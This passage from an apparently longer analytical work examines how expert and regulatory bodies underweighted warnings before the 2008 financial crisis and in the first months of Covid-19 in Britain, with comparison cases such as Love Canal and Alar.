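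Members of the Federal Open Market Committee mostly did not connect the parts of the crisis. The vocabulary of macroeconomics, which deals with growth, inflation and employment, dominated their meetings throughout. A close reading of the transcripts also found that members discussed falling house prices mainly as something that would reduce spending and building, and did not trace the losses through mortgage securities to the banks. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the committee left interest rates unchanged. *Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017), the published version of the study, adds that members tended to interpret uncomfortable facts in a positive light and to treat anomalies as normal.

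There is strong evidence that the committee's discussions were fragmented, but it is less clear how much this tells us about the whole Federal Reserve. The committee meets to set interest rates, so one would expect its members to talk about growth and inflation, while other officials supervised banks. The Fed had also cut rates from 5.25 to 2 per cent between September 2007 and April 2008 and had lent heavily to banks. Its officials therefore recognised that markets were in trouble, but they underestimated how far the trouble would spread.

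The transcripts also show how publicity affects a committee. Until 1993, most members did not know that the Fed kept verbatim records of their meetings. The committee then agreed to release the records after a delay. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found that after this change members prepared more carefully but were also more reluctant to stand out, both as predicted. A measure of members' influence on one another suggested that the first effect was larger. The study covered monetary policy debates in general, so it cannot establish whether more privacy would have led anyone to speak up about mortgages.

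### Britain's Financial Services Authority

In Britain, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, while the Bank of England set interest rates and monitored financial stability. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, got about three quarters of its funding from financial markets instead of savers. When markets stopped lending in August 2007, it could not replace the money, and in September depositors queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it the following February.

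Adair Turner became chairman of the FSA in September 2008 and in March 2009 published a review of what had gone wrong. The Turner Review criticised the belief that market prices reflect true values and that financial innovation must be useful if people pay for it. FSA supervisors had assumed that a bank's managers were better placed than a regulator to judge its business. They therefore checked whether the bank had proper procedures and suitable people, and rarely asked whether its strategy was sound. They also concentrated on individual firms. The Bank of England analysed wider risks but had no tools for acting on them, so Turner concluded that neither institution had taken responsibility for the system as a whole.

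Politicians had encouraged this approach. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that respectable companies found the FSA hugely inhibiting, and the chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised business that regulation would have a limited as well as a light touch. Turner told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that, before the crisis, all the pressure on the FSA had been to be less intrusive. Parliament had also required the FSA to consider Britain's competitiveness as a financial centre. The FSA was legally independent of ministers and was funded by fees on the firms it regulated, but neither arrangement protected it from the widespread opinion that London was prospering because its regulators were easy to deal with.

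### Whether insulation explains the failure

Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve terms of up to fourteen years and do not depend on Congress for their budget. The IMF is even further from voters. The BIS is more distant than either, since its members are central banks and hardly anyone outside finance has heard of it. Yet it gave some of the best warnings, so distance from the public is not enough by itself to make an institution miss risks. BIS economists may have found it easier to give unwelcome warnings because they regulated no banks and would not have to defend a decision to raise anyone's interest rates, but they also had no authority to act on what they saw.

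Public pressure also seems unlikely to have helped. By mid-2006 American newspapers and magazines were full of talk about a housing bubble, and the FBI had warned of an epidemic of mortgage fraud in 2004. Yet few voters demanded stricter lending, because rising prices made owners richer and easy credit let other people buy homes. A regulator who followed public opinion would probably have done even less. This supports Kuran and Sunstein's view that an agency needs some protection from voters to deal with dangers that the public ignores.

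Other kinds of insulation mattered more. Born lost her authority because industry and more powerful officials wanted it gone and Congress could take it away. IMF staff could not comfortably criticise the governments that owned the Fund. Born's agency and the IMF both needed more protection from politicians, but that would have solved only part of the problem. The IMF also paid too little attention to outside analysts, and the Federal Reserve made little use of the warnings it heard at its own conference. Greenspan had long been confident that lenders would look after their own interests. This confidence suited the lenders but did not result from lobbying, and in October 2008 he told Congress that he had found a flaw in it.

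### Whether anyone could have known

Few people predicted when the crisis would start, or that the failure of Lehman Brothers would turn it into a panic, and a common defence is that nobody could have predicted it. But a regulator can recognise danger without knowing when a crisis will start, just as a fire inspector can say that a building with blocked exits and bad wiring is dangerous without knowing when it will burn. The IMF's evaluators asked only whether the Fund had recognised the weaknesses that made a crisis possible, and did not criticise it for failing to forecast one. These weaknesses included rising debt, poor lending standards, dependence on short-term funding and high house prices, all of which were visible to some degree by 2006.

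The precautions available were not very expensive. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, surveyed research on what extra capital costs and what banking crises cost. Its median estimates were that each additional percentage point of capital reduces annual output by 0.09 per cent, and that a crisis costs 63 per cent of a year's output in total. On these figures the extra capital is worth having if it lowers the annual chance of a crisis by more than

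0.09 ÷ 63 ≈ 1 in 700

If output eventually recovers fully, the committee's estimate of the loss falls to 19 per cent, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 210. Banking crises had occurred in the countries it studied about once every 20 to 25 years. At the low levels of capital that banks held in 2006, an extra percentage point would very probably have met either threshold. Regulators did not have this calculation at the time, but they knew that banking crises were costly and not especially rare. Their failure to require more capital, or even to collect information on who owed what to whom, is therefore good evidence of underweighting, although their failure to foresee the particular panic of September 2008 is not.

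### The reforms and how they have worked

After 2008, governments made public bodies responsible for the financial system as a whole. The United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, and the European Union set up a Systemic Risk Board. Britain abolished the FSA, moved bank supervision to the Bank of England and gave the Bank a Financial Policy Committee (FPC). The FPC publishes a record of its meetings. It can also make recommendations to regulators, who must either follow them or publicly explain why they haven't. Neither Okamura at NISA nor Rajan at the IMF had that power. The United States and Europe pushed standard derivatives into central clearing houses and required firms to report their trades, much as Born had anticipated in her questions.

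Regulators also raised the minimum amount of high-quality capital and began regular stress tests of whether each bank would survive an imagined recession. New international rules added a countercyclical buffer, which is extra capital that regulators can demand during a boom and release in a slump. The standard guide for setting it, based on the work of Borio and his colleagues, is the gap between credit and its long-term trend. Britain raised its buffer to 1 per cent before the pandemic, cut it to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending, and later raised it to 2 per cent. The United States has never set its buffer above zero.

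Banks came through the pandemic well, partly because governments supported their borrowers. A better test of the reforms came in Britain in September 2022. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to buy long-dated government bonds, a strategy called liability-driven investment. A rise of one percentage point in the interest rate on a very long bond cuts its price by roughly a fifth, so a fund that had borrowed two thirds of the purchase price would lose about three fifths of its own money. After the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September, bond prices fell very fast. Lenders demanded more collateral, and the funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by offering to buy up to £65 billion of bonds, and bought about £19 billion.

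The FPC had known about this risk. In 2018 it examined whether pension funds could meet demands for collateral if interest rates rose suddenly by one percentage point, and concluded that they could. The actual rise was larger and faster. The test had been too mild, a fault that the IMF's evaluators had also found in stress tests before 2008. The FPC could not directly order pension funds to hold more cash, because other regulators oversaw them. In March 2023 it recommended that the funds be able to withstand a rise of at least two and a half percentage points. The Bank's quick response prevented a much worse outcome, but the reforms had not stopped borrowing, shared exposures and forced sales from combining again outside the banks.

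Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 because it had put deposits into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and more than 90 per cent of its deposits were too large for insurance to cover in full. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and the next morning they tried to withdraw another $100 billion. The government guaranteed all the deposits to stop the panic from spreading, even though the rules had treated the bank as too small to need the strictest supervision.

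Federal Reserve supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems. According to a review published that April by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice-chair for supervision, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Congress had relaxed the rules for banks of this size in 2018, after lobbying by the bank's chief executive and others, and the Fed relaxed them further the next year. Barr also found that supervisors felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Stress tests would not have helped much, because interest rates fell in the Fed's main scenarios at the time.

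By 2025 governments were again worried that financial regulation was holding back growth. Britain had already given its regulators a secondary objective in 2023 of promoting growth and international competitiveness, which revived a weak form of the dual mandate that MAFF and METI had held. In December 2025 the FPC reduced its benchmark for banks' capital from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets, the first cut since the crisis. It argued, perhaps correctly, that banks had become safer. In the United States the Fed relaxed a limit on the largest banks' borrowing, effective April 2026, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Financial Stability Oversight Council should pay more attention to rules that harm growth.

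The Fed also proposed in October 2025 to publish the models behind its stress tests and to consult on the scenarios in advance. Banks had complained that secret models made their capital requirements unpredictable, and outside experts could find mistakes in published models. But banks could also rearrange their holdings to pass a test they have already seen, and if they all do so in the same way, the test will create a new shared exposure. The Bank of England is also examining lending by private funds, which has grown quickly outside the banking rules. In December 2025 it began an exercise, which the funds joined voluntarily, to find out how they and the banks that lend to them would together respond to a severe downturn.

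## The first months of Covid-19

On 31 December 2019 health officials in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Twelve weeks later Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, ordered people to stay at home. Financial regulators had years to notice the debts that brought down the banks in 2008, but the scientists and ministers dealing with Covid-19 had to judge an epidemic that was doubling every few days, with very few tests to measure it.

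### SAGE and NERVTAG

Two expert committees advised the British government on the virus. The New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group, or NERVTAG, is a permanent committee that assesses new viruses for the health department and the chief medical officer for England. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, meets only during emergencies and draws on whichever sciences are relevant. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired SAGE, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, was co-chair. Its subgroups included SPI-M-O, which modelled the epidemic, and SPI-B, which advised on behaviour.

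SAGE was supposed to advise on science and leave policy to ministers. Neil Ferguson, a SAGE participant who led a team of epidemic modellers at Imperial College London and also sat on NERVTAG, writes in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) that members heard this repeatedly. SAGE's official written output was its minutes, which set out an agreed view after each meeting. Hallett (2025), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, writes in its second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, that this practice followed a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic that had asked for a single, rounded statement of scientific advice. Because the minutes give an agreed view, someone who reads only them may not learn how much the experts disagreed.

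Vallance and Whitty chose the first participants, many of whom had modelled earlier epidemics such as Ebola. Vallance accepted that they tended to invite people they already knew. Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol, told the inquiry that Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had dominated SPI-M-O, and that its advice was less robust as a result. Still, SAGE included several of the world's leading specialists in the subject, whereas a lack of specialists had weakened Southwood's working party on BSE. SAGE was insulated from other scientists mainly because it worked in private. The government did not publish a list of participants until May 2020, so outsiders could not tell who was giving the advice or check the reasoning behind it.

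### A plan for influenza

British pandemic planning was mostly about influenza. The 2017 public risk register warned that an influenza pandemic could infect half the population and kill up to 750,000 people, whereas another new infection might kill up to 100. The second figure was based on a disease like SARS, which spreads mostly from people who are visibly ill, so hospitals can contain it. The register had no scenario for a virus from another family that spread as widely as influenza.

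The 2011 national strategy stated that trying to halt a new influenza virus would waste public health resources. This was reasonable for influenza, because people usually pass it on within about three days of catching it, which is too fast for contact tracers, and manufacturers can produce a vaccine within months. People who caught the new coronavirus took six or seven days to pass it on, so tracers had more of a chance, but nobody knew whether a vaccine was possible. The strategy nevertheless encouraged officials to plan for getting through an epidemic instead of stopping one. In 2016 officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, in an exercise called Alice. The exercise raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but planning for influenza continued much as before.

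The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It found that the 2011 strategy was outdated and inflexible, and that the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. It also found that advisers had too little freedom to dissent, that outsiders rarely challenged them, and that groupthink often undermined their advice. According to Pulse's *Overrun health service had no chance of coping with pandemic*, the inquiry's recommendations included bringing in people from outside government to challenge groupthink and creating an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness.

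Groupthink explains the planning better than it explains what happened on SAGE. The planners shared an assumption about which virus would come and seldom had to defend it. SAGE's members argued a good deal in March 2020, though the minutes left out much of the argument.

### January and February 2020

The first warning reached the UK's expert advisers quickly. On 3 January Jonathan Van Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, forwarded Peter Horby, the chairman of NERVTAG, a bulletin about 27 patients in Wuhan, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. NERVTAG discussed the outbreak on 13 January, and SAGE first met on 22 January. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January, and England confirmed its first two cases the next day.

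By 10 February Ferguson's team had estimated that about 1 per cent of infected people would die. The government's worst case assumed that up to 80 per cent of the population might catch the virus. In a country of 67 million people, that would mean more than 500,000 deaths. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, later said it was clear in February that the epidemic would overwhelm the National Health Service (NHS), and that civil servants would have known of the concern (BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*).

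Ministers were slow to act on this. Johnson did not chair a meeting of COBR, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March. In late January Matt Hancock, the health secretary, had told the prime minister's chief adviser that his department had full plans for a pandemic, but its plan was for a different virus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* states that misleading assurances from the health department, and a general belief that the country was well prepared, worsened the failure to recognise the threat. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publication day, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month".

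NERVTAG also missed a chance to raise the alarm. On 21 February it agreed that the risk to the British public should stay at "moderate". John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, had joined by telephone and could not make himself heard over a bad connection. He emailed afterwards to say he thought the risk was high, because the virus was already spreading in South Korea, Japan and Singapore as well as China, but this did not change the group's assessment.

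A lockdown in February would have been a drastic response to uncertain evidence, but preparation was cheap. To illustrate with invented figures for cost and effect, suppose that spending £1 billion on laboratories and contact tracers would have prevented a tenth of 500,000 deaths. If the government valued each life at £1 million, the benefit would have been £50 billion, and the programme was worth funding if the chance of such an epidemic was above 2 per cent. That threshold would still be low if the programme had cost several times as much. By late February Ferguson was highly confident that demand for hospital care would reach several times normal capacity. The slow preparations are therefore the clearest case of underweighting the risk in these months.

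### What the tests missed

Until March, Public Health England (PHE), the agency that investigated outbreaks, mostly tested people who had symptoms and had recently been to a high-risk area. This rule missed people who had caught the virus locally, and it made the epidemic look contained because nearly every confirmed patient had a link to travel. Ferguson writes that when doctors started limited testing in intensive care units and general practices, they detected community transmission almost at once.

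Travellers were also bringing the virus from places the rule did not cover. Louis du Plessis and colleagues later compared the genetic sequences of British samples and found that the virus had entered the country more than a thousand times, mostly from elsewhere in Europe and hardly ever directly from China.

PHE had too few staff and laboratories to search much harder for cases. SAGE heard on 18 February that PHE could trace the contacts of about five new patients a week, and might be able to increase that to fifty. PHE's budget for 2019–20 was £287 million, which Hallett compares with the £37 billion that the government later allocated to its test and trace service. On 12 March the government stopped testing most people outside hospital because it did not have enough tests. Four days later the country had 1,543 confirmed cases in total, while SAGE thought there might be 5,000 to 10,000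 new infections every day.

Infections without symptoms also made the virus harder to detect. Chinese doctors described an infected child with no symptoms in January, but British officials waited for firmer proof that people without symptoms could infect others. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025) quotes the inquiry's criticism of the failure to assume that they could. Like MAFF with BSE, the officials treated missing evidence as a reason to wait.

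### What a week's delay costs

When infections double every d days, their number after t days is

N × 2^(t/d)

where N is the number at the start. On 16 March SAGE thought cases might be doubling every five or six days. A week later, it estimated that the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three to four days. Over one week, infections grow 2.4 times with a doubling time of 5.5 days, and four times with a doubling time of 3.5 days. If controls then make infections fall at the same rate whenever they begin, the total for the rest of the wave grows by the same factor. Starting a week late would therefore mean two to four times as many deaths from then on.

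Deaths were also a late signal, because people who died of Covid-19 typically did so about three weeks after infection. If infections double every 3.5 days, they double six times in three weeks, so a country that records ten deaths today has enough new infections today to cause 640 deaths in a single day three weeks from now. A minister who waited for deaths to justify a lockdown was responding to the epidemic as it had been three weeks earlier, when it was about one sixty-fourth the size.

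### From containment to lockdown

The government's plan of 3 March was to contain the virus and then delay its spread. Once containment failed, a government could choose between two strategies. Mitigation slows an epidemic and protects the most vulnerable, but lets the virus spread until enough people are immune. Suppression cuts contact so sharply that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and the epidemic shrinks. Earlier is always better for suppression, but Ferguson explains that governments can introduce mitigation measures later, preferably a month or so before the peak. Until 13 March SAGE discussed timing only on the assumption that the government had chosen mitigation.

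On 5 March SAGE accepted that the virus was spreading within Britain, but recorded in its minutes that there were no scientific grounds to move away from containment. Ferguson disagreed with this. SAGE also concluded that there was no evidence that banning very large gatherings would reduce transmission, partly because football supporters kept out of a stadium might watch the match together in a pub.

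At the meeting on 10 March, Ferguson asked officials from the prime minister's office if they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He then wrote in an email to one of them, Ben Warner, that the current plan was rational if ministers understood and accepted the likely toll, and that drastic restrictions could be worse than the disease. He thought the worst outcome would be to begin mitigation and decide halfway through the crisis that the toll was unacceptable. The government changed course within a week.

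Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's, argued openly for suppression in a paper that SPI-M-O considered on 11 March. He expected people to avoid each other once hospitals were full, which would prolong the epidemic and leave between 400,000 and 1.7 million dead. Ferguson thought some of Riley's assumptions were hard to defend. The two also disagreed about whether a scientific adviser should recommend a policy.

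On 13 March Ferguson asked the NHS England representatives at SAGE whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios. They said no. He had heard this informally before, but never at a SAGE meeting. He describes the meeting as sometimes tense and heated, and says the minutes barely reflect this. On 14 March more than 200 outside scientists signed a public letter calling for stricter measures. The same day, Ferguson's team prepared slides comparing the two strategies, which he believes senior ministers saw the next morning.

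On 16 March the government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact and asked whole households to isolate if one member fell ill. Ferguson's team published its modelling, known as Report 9, the same day, partly because of public pressure. Report 9 concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, though it warned that long-term success was not certain. Schools, pubs and restaurants closed on 20 March, and Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March.

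### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett's second report, published on 20 November 2025, called the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late". She concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and thought that earlier voluntary restrictions might have shortened it or even made it unnecessary. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) cites modelling in which a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

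The figure comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), which Ferguson co-wrote. The model divided people by age, region and stage of infection (susceptible, newly infected, infectious or recovered), and treated care homes and hospitals separately. The researchers adjusted the rate of transmission, letting it change around the dates of the main policies, until the model reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys. They then reran the model with the lockdown a week earlier.

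In the scenario where lockdown began on 16 March instead of 23 March, first-wave deaths fell from an estimated 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 per cent range of 15,900 to 38,400. The earlier lockdown could therefore have prevented as few as about 10,000 deaths or as many as 33,000. Locking down a week later than 23 March raised the toll to 132,800. These scenarios assume that people would have responded to restrictions on 16 March much as they did on 23 March, when they had seen more deaths. They also cover only the first wave, and Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the inquiry did not claim a lower toll for the whole pandemic.

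In February 2026 *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, said that the inquiry's executive summary was wrong to write that modelling had "established" the number. The regulator had also learned from Ferguson that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The inquiry's secretary replied that the wording had been too definitive but the finding on timing rested on all the evidence (Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*).

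Moving both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier removes a week of growth from the period before 16 March, when infections were rising fastest. Moving only the lockdown removes the week from 16 to 23 March, when people were already avoiding each other, and so probably saves fewer lives. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2020) used the dates of deaths to estimate when people were infected, and found that fatal infections were probably falling before the full lockdown began. This method depends on knowing how long people took to die after infection, and an error of a few days would matter. But if Wood is right, a compulsory lockdown on 16 March would have added fairly little, while starting the voluntary measures on 9 March could have saved a great many lives.

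The epidemiologists Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that a scenario model only explores a "what if" and cannot prove what would have happened, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. That is true, but it applies to any judgement about an alternative history, including the judgement that a week made no difference. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, which used a different model and also introduced both sets of measures a week earlier, found 74 per cent fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. One would expect a 74 per cent reduction if cases had been doubling every 3.6 days. The two studies give different numbers, but both support the conclusion that acting a week earlier would have prevented many first-wave deaths.

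### Errors of advice and errors of decision

Hallett found that SAGE "did work well" and gave high-quality advice under great pressure, and the inquiry did not blame the delay on bad science. The government hampered SAGE by not stating its aims or which measures it would rule out. Edmunds told her that the modellers had been slow to examine lockdowns in detail because they did not know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers were in turn waiting for scientific advice on what was possible. The scientists in 2020 were careful not to make policy, whereas in the BSE affair ministers had left too much of it to their advisory committee, SEAC.

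SAGE also made mistakes. It underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing, and on 5 March it kept to containment although it knew the virus was spreading undetected. Ferguson remembers no serious discussion at SAGE before late March of when a vaccine might arrive, although this determined how long suppression would have to last. He also admits that until the week of 9 March he expressed his worries only in measured terms, partly because he believes scientists have no more right than other citizens to decide policy. But he could have described the danger more bluntly without recommending any policy.

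Ministers and officials were responsible for other failures. They did not expand testing in time or make sure that NHS planning matched the forecasts they had received. From 13 March they knew that hospitals could not cope under a mitigation strategy, but they still moved to lockdown in steps over ten days. Some hesitation was understandable, because a lockdown would do enormous harm and nobody knew if people could sustain it. They had much less excuse for failing to ask in February what they would do if the forecasts were right.

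Responsibility for the idea of "behavioural fatigue" is harder to assign. At a press conference on 9 March, Whitty warned that if restrictions began too early, people might tire of them when they mattered most. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking to see the evidence, and members of SPI-B said the idea had not come from them. Hallett cites the episode as an example of unclear accountability, because the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office had their own behavioural teams. The fear had some basis. Anna Petherick and colleagues later found that people in 14 countries gradually kept less distance from each other during 2020, but the decline was modest. It was a poor reason for a delay that would let the epidemic grow severalfold. The argument influenced officials in March mainly because they were still planning to time their measures for the peak.

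SAGE was well insulated from the public, but this probably did not improve its judgement. By mid-March many people wanted stricter measures, and their demand to see the modelling helped to make Report 9 public. Officials had also worried about appearing alarmist, with some reason after the mild pandemic of 2009 and the American swine flu programme of 1976. But in an exponential epidemic, acting late does far more harm than a few weeks of unnecessary preparation.

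### Airborne spread

The WHO made its best-known mistake on 28 March 2020, when it stated as fact on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne. It held that the virus spread mainly through contaminated surfaces and droplets from coughs and sneezes, which fall to the ground within a metre or two. Handwashing and distancing protect against these kinds of spread. But breathing and talking also release much smaller particles, called aerosols, which can float across a room and build up in stale air. Ventilation and good masks matter more against aerosols.

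In early April 2020 Lidia Morawska, a physicist who studies aerosols, and a group of colleagues put the case for airborne spread to the WHO's advisers, but could not persuade them. On 6 July she and the chemist and physician Donald Milton published an appeal supported by 237 other scientists. Three days later the WHO accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In April 2021 it stated more clearly that aerosols could carry the infection beyond conversational distance, and that December it used the word "airborne" on its public information page.

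The WHO had some reason for caution. In hospitals, "airborne" was a technical term for diseases such as measles, and applying it meant requiring special masks that were then scarce. Direct proof was also hard to obtain. But the WHO told the public that airborne spread did not happen, rather than that the evidence was incomplete. Its advisers on the question came largely from hospital infection control, and they gave too little weight to the physicists and engineers who knew how particles move through air. The WHO failed because it was insulated from outside experts, though in this case those experts were free to criticise it publicly and eventually changed its position.

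### The first American test

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test for the virus and began sending it to state laboratories in early February 2020. Within days, many reported positive results from samples known to contain no virus. The CDC acknowledged the problem on 12 February. Its scientists later found that one component was contaminated and that the chemicals in another could react with each other and produce a false signal.

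University and commercial laboratories could also make tests, so the faulty batch need not have caused a long delay. But once the government declared an emergency, laboratories needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before using their own tests. The rule was meant to protect patients from unreliable tests, but for most of February it left the country dependent on a CDC test that did not work. On 26 February officials allowed laboratories to use the CDC's kit without the troublesome component, and on 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start using their own tests before it had approved them.

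In Seattle, Helen Chu and her colleagues were collecting nasal swabs for a study of influenza. Officials would not let them test the swabs for the coronavirus because their laboratory lacked the required certification and the volunteers had not consented to that test. They went ahead anyway on 25 February and quickly found an infected teenager who had not travelled abroad. The virus had been circulating in the city unnoticed. The CDC had plenty of expertise, but the system gave it a near monopoly on testing, so a mistake in one laboratory left the whole country unable to track the virus properly.

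### Denmark acts first

On 11 March, twelve days before the British lockdown, the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that schools would close and that most public employees would work from home. Denmark had not yet reported a death. Its health authority had not recommended such broad measures, because it thought restrictions should be proportionate to the evidence, but Frederiksen preferred to act before the evidence was complete. An independent review for the Danish parliament in 2021 found that her office had driven the decision.

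By 1 July Denmark had recorded about 600 deaths, or roughly 100 per million people. England had an estimated 48,600, or about 860 per million. Timing does not explain the whole difference, because England also had a much larger capital city, probably far more infections by mid-March, and many more deaths in care homes. But the comparison counts against the idea that experts would always do better with less political interference, since in Denmark a politician recognised the harm a delay might do sooner than her own health agency did.

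Frederiksen had concentrated decisions in one office, which made the government faster but left fewer people to stop a mistake. In November 2020 her government ordered farmers to kill all the country's mink, about 15 million animals, because a mutated virus was spreading among them. It then emerged that ministers had no legal power to order the killing of healthy herds.

### Reforms after the pandemic

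The British government abolished PHE and in October 2021 gave its work on infectious diseases to a new UK Health Security Agency. In the autumn of 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, a large national rehearsal for a pandemic. Hallett had meanwhile recommended a register of experts, refreshed through open applications, so that the organisers of the next SAGE would not have to rely on people they knew. She also wanted the advisory groups to understand the government's aims better. The register should be easier to achieve, because advisers can understand those aims only if ministers settle on them, which no appointment procedure can ensure.

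The UK Government (2026) published its response to Hallett's second report on 25 March and said it was acting on her findings about what had gone wrong. Whether the new arrangements work will depend partly on money. Hallett found that years of tight budgets had weakened the public health agencies, and laboratories that stand idle between epidemics are an obvious target for cuts.

Governments have also amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. Under the old version, the WHO could declare only one level of international emergency. On 22 and 23 January 2020, its emergency committee was divided over whether to recommend this, and the WHO declared an emergency a week later. Many governments took little notice until 11 March, when the WHO's director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the regulations.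 The amendments, which took effect in September 2025, add a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". It applies to an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.

The WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before most countries are in serious trouble, which should make the warning harder to overlook. The WHO still cannot order a government to close schools or buy tests. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty, and left the WHO in January 2026.

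## Comparison cases: false alarms, an expert overreaction and a danger caught in time

BSE, Fukushima, the banking crisis and Covid-19 are well known because real dangers got past the people whose job was to watch for them. These cases can show how an insulated body goes wrong, but not how often, because a sample that includes only failures has selection bias.

Studying only the failures of insulated bodies cannot show how often they miss real dangers. Suppose these bodies judged 1,000 warnings and missed four real dangers. They caught nine in ten of the real dangers if 40 of the warnings concerned one, but only one in five if just five did. Even the worse record would count against insulation only if bodies more exposed to outside pressure did better with the same warnings.

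Selection bias also makes it harder to identify causes. If four committees that missed a danger all met in private, privacy may still not explain their failure, because committees that got the answer right may have met in private too. Successes are harder to study because governments rarely hold inquiries into disasters that did not happen. A fair comparison needs cases from every cell of this table.

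| | Experts raised the alarm | Experts dismissed or played down the danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger real** | Caught: thalidomide in the United States | Missed threat: BSE, Fukushima, the 2008 crisis, early Covid-19 |
| **Danger absent or minor** | False alarm: swine flu in 1976 | Rightly dismissed: the MMR vaccine and autism; more doubtfully, Alar and Love Canal |

The cells are approximate because experts often disagree. Yanosuke Hirai's insistence on building the Onagawa nuclear plant on high ground also belongs in the top-left cell. So do the BIS economists' warnings about credit booms, although few regulators acted on them.

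### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example of a harmful availability cascade is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into the canal. It covered the waste with soil and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. A school went up on the site, with more than 200 houses around it. After several very wet years the canal overflowed in 1976, and tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. Kuran and Sunstein write that the EPA did not consider these levels threatening.

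In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a resident, read alarming newspaper stories about the site and began going door to door to organise her neighbours. In August the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to move out. Residents asked why a place unsafe for infants was safe for everyone else, much as the Phillips inquiry later asked about baby food and BSE. The governor, who was facing an election, agreed to move 239 families.

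Much less evidence supported the second evacuation. In May 1980 the press reported a leaked study that the EPA's reviewers had not yet checked. It had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work. Scientists later discredited the chromosome study, and state health researchers found no abnormal pattern of illness. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that the contamination, "assuming it occurred", ever put anyone at significant risk.

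That is too sceptical, because the contamination did occur. The EPA's 1982 survey, which they cite as finding none, detected chemicals in the ring of houses nearest the canal and in nearby storm drains. Its reassuring conclusion applied to the wider area, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, objected that the survey could not show this area was safe either. Hansen and Tickner classify Love Canal as a real risk in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. When state researchers traced former residents decades later, they found no overall excess of cancer but somewhat more premature births than expected among women who had lived there while pregnant, though the numbers were small.

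Moving the families whose basements contained the chemicals was therefore a reasonable precaution. The 1980 evacuation is a better example of a cascade. But the state's own health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril", so Love Canal was not a case of calm experts facing a frightened public.

### Alar and the MMR vaccine

Growers sprayed Alar on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their appearance. Alar contains a small amount of UDMH, a chemical that caused tumours in rodents at high doses. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, estimated that Alar would cause cancer in 4,700 to 6,200 preschool children, or about one in 4,200 of those exposed. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the estimate in front of a picture of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. One caller asked whether to take apple juice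 to a toxic waste dump, and schools stopped serving apples.

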